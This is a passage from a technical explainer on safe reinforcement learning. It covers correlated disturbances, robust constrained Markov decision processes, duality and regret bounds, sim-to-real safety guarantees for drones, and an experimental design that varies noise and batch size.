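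The correlation between disturbances within an episode also matters. Suppose each gust moves a drone by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the drone makes no correction. If the gusts are independent, they partly cancel, and the drone's displacement after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the simulator instead draws one gust at the start and repeats it at every step, the standard deviation is 10 metres. A histogram of single gusts, collected over many flights, would look the same in both cases. Independent noise, the usual choice in simulators, therefore poorly represents steady wind, a worn tyre or a badly calibrated sensor.

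*TCRL* (2026) trains agents under a cost constraint against an adversary whose disturbances are linked over time. According to the abstract, the agents withstood these disturbances and also remained safe under independent ones.

An adversary is a stricter test than random noise because it can choose the worst direction and moment. A robot on a ledge might withstand thousands of random pushes and still fall after one ordinary-sized push while turning. Average results under random noise can hide this weakness, since the dangerous combination of direction and timing seldom occurs.

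Finally, a noise level is hard to interpret without knowing how much error the real machine has. A test with a standard deviation of 0.05 is reassuring if the real motors are off by 0.01, but not if they are off by 0.2. Experiments are more informative when they raise the noise until the method fails and report where that happens. SafeExplorer's omitted row is the most useful one for this purpose, because it indicates that falls increase sharply somewhere between 0.10 and 0.20.

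### Robust Markov decision processes

A theorem can cover all disturbances within a stated range, including those that nobody has simulated. A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an *uncertainty set* 𝒫 of possible transition models, usually all those within some distance of a central, or *nominal*, model. With a cost limit, the problem becomes

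$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_r^{\pi,P}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal P}V_c^{\pi,P}\le b.$$

In the two-route example, suppose the fast route's failure rate could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.12. A robust policy must stay within the cost limit of 0.05 even at the highest rate, so it takes the fast route about 42% of the time (0.05/0.12) instead of 50%. If the rate could be as high as 0.2, the share drops to 25%. The calculation is the same as with an upper confidence bound, but a range that allows for model error does not shrink with more simulated data.

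The guarantee holds only for transition models in the set. At a failure rate of 0.13, the policy designed for rates up to 0.12 has a cost of 0.054, which exceeds the limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes other than errors in the transition model. Liu and colleagues, who study misspecified objectives, point out that the function used to judge a policy may differ between training and deployment.

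Robustness also makes the problem harder to compute. For arbitrary uncertainty sets, even evaluating one policy's worst case is NP-hard in general. Most methods therefore assume a *rectangular* set, in which the worst transition probabilities for each state and action do not depend on those for any other. A program can then work backwards one step at a time:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s').$$

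For the sets that Dong and colleagues use, shifting at most ρ/2 of the probability from the best next states to the worst gives the worst-case value. For example, if an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a state worth 0, its worst-case value at ρ = 0.2 is 0.8.

Rectangular sets can be too pessimistic because they ignore common causes. Suppose a trip crosses two bridges. A north wind raises the failure rate on the first bridge from 0.05 to 0.15, and a south wind does the same on the second. Exactly one of these winds blows during any trip, so the expected number of failures is always 0.20. The worst case in a rectangular set combines the worst wind for each bridge, which gives 0.30.

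Planning for a whole set of environments need not take much more data than planning for one. Dong and colleagues analyze an algorithm that learns only from the nominal environment. They prove that its total shortfall in worst-case reward over K episodes is at most about H²S√(AK), where H is the episode length and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The set's radius ρ appears only inside a logarithm. Still, with 25 states, four actions and 20 steps per episode, the bound guarantees an average shortfall of 1 only after about 400 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem covers reward but not a cost limit.

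Cost limits cause a further difficulty. Lagrangian methods for ordinary CMDPs work because a suitable multiplier recovers the best constrained value, a property called *strong duality*. According to Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the robust problem loses the convexity on which this property rests. They also prove that limits on peak cost can break strong duality even without an uncertainty set. They therefore replace the constrained problem with a single objective:

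$$\min_{\pi}\;\max\Big\{\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta},\;C(\pi)-b\Big\},$$

where J is the worst-case expected loss of reward, between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and C is the worst-case peak cost from their recursion. If β is at least 1/((1 − γ)ε), the solution exceeds the limit by no more than ε. The proof is short. Any policy within the limit gives an objective of at most ε, so the best policy must do at least as well, and its excess cost can't be larger than the objective. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, β must be at least 1,000. This is an exact-solve guarantee, whereas the algorithm in the experiments estimates both quantities from samples and improves the policy with PPO.

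Sometimes designers know exactly how a simulator differs from the real machine. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, train a drone in a simplified model that assumes it takes on any commanded tilt at once. On the full system, a controller needs time to reach that tilt. If the policy stays safe in the simplified model with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability on the full system is at least

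$$1-\delta-\frac{L\,(e_0+kD)}{1-\alpha}.$$

e₀ is the initial tilt error, α bounds the fraction of the error that remains after each step, and D bounds the total expected change in the commands. k measures how much those changes add to the error, and L measures how strongly an error affects the drone's movement. With δ = 0.05, L = 0.1, α = k = 0.5, D = 1 and no initial error, the guaranteed probability is 85%. If the policy changes its commands ten times as much, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

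### Crossing batch size with noise

Added noise usually makes outcomes more random and estimates less accurate. Researchers can separate these effects by varying noise and batch size independently in a problem small enough to solve exactly.

The first example uses the two routes. The fast route's expected cost stays at 0.1 per trip, but the cost is either 0.1 on every trip, 1 on one trip in ten, or 10 on one trip in a hundred. The exact optimum is the same in all three cases, so any violation must come from the learner. The plug-in policy's average constraint violation in each case is as follows.

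| Cost of the fast route | 100 trips | 1,000 trips | 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on one trip in 10 | 0.0089 | 0.0022 | 0.0006 |
| 10 on one trip in 100 | 0.0183 | 0.0094 | 0.0023 |

Violations follow a pattern typical of sampling error. They rise with noise and fall with batch size, and when costs are ten times rarer and ten times larger, the learner needs roughly ten times as many trips to keep violations at the same level.

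A learner designed for deterministic environments treats the first cost it observes as certain. Without noise, it finds the exact optimum. If failures occur on one trip in ten, the first trip has no failure 90% of the time, and the learner then always takes the fast route, so its average violation is 0.045. That figure is the same for 100 trips and for 10,000, because the learner uses only the first trip's cost. An experiment without noise would not reveal this flaw, even with large batches, and in one with noise but a single batch size, the flaw could look like sampling error.

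A slippery grid with a few dangerous cells would extend the test to sequences of decisions. Researchers could use slip probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and batches of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 episodes, with 200 training runs for each combination, or 3,200 in all. For a grid this small, a program can find the optimal policy by linear programming and calculate the true expected cost of every learned policy, which avoids the measurement error of test episodes. With 200 runs per combination, the standard error of the share of runs that break the limit is at most 3.5 percentage points.

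Slipping also raises the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. With a fixed cost limit, the Slater margin (the gap between the limit and that lowest cost) would shrink as noise increased, making the problem harder for a second reason. The researchers should therefore adjust the limit at each slip probability to keep the margin constant, and recalculate the optimum each time.

The same design could test explanations that authors currently have to leave untested. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) tracks worst-case reward and cost during training in small simulated problems, and attributes minor fluctuations in some runs to sampling noise and model estimation errors "under higher perturbations". If sampling noise is the cause, the fluctuations should shrink as the batch grows, at every level of perturbation. If they remain, the algorithm itself is the more likely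 cause. Repeating the experiment on the same grid with a neural network in place of a table would show how much function approximation adds to the fluctuations.
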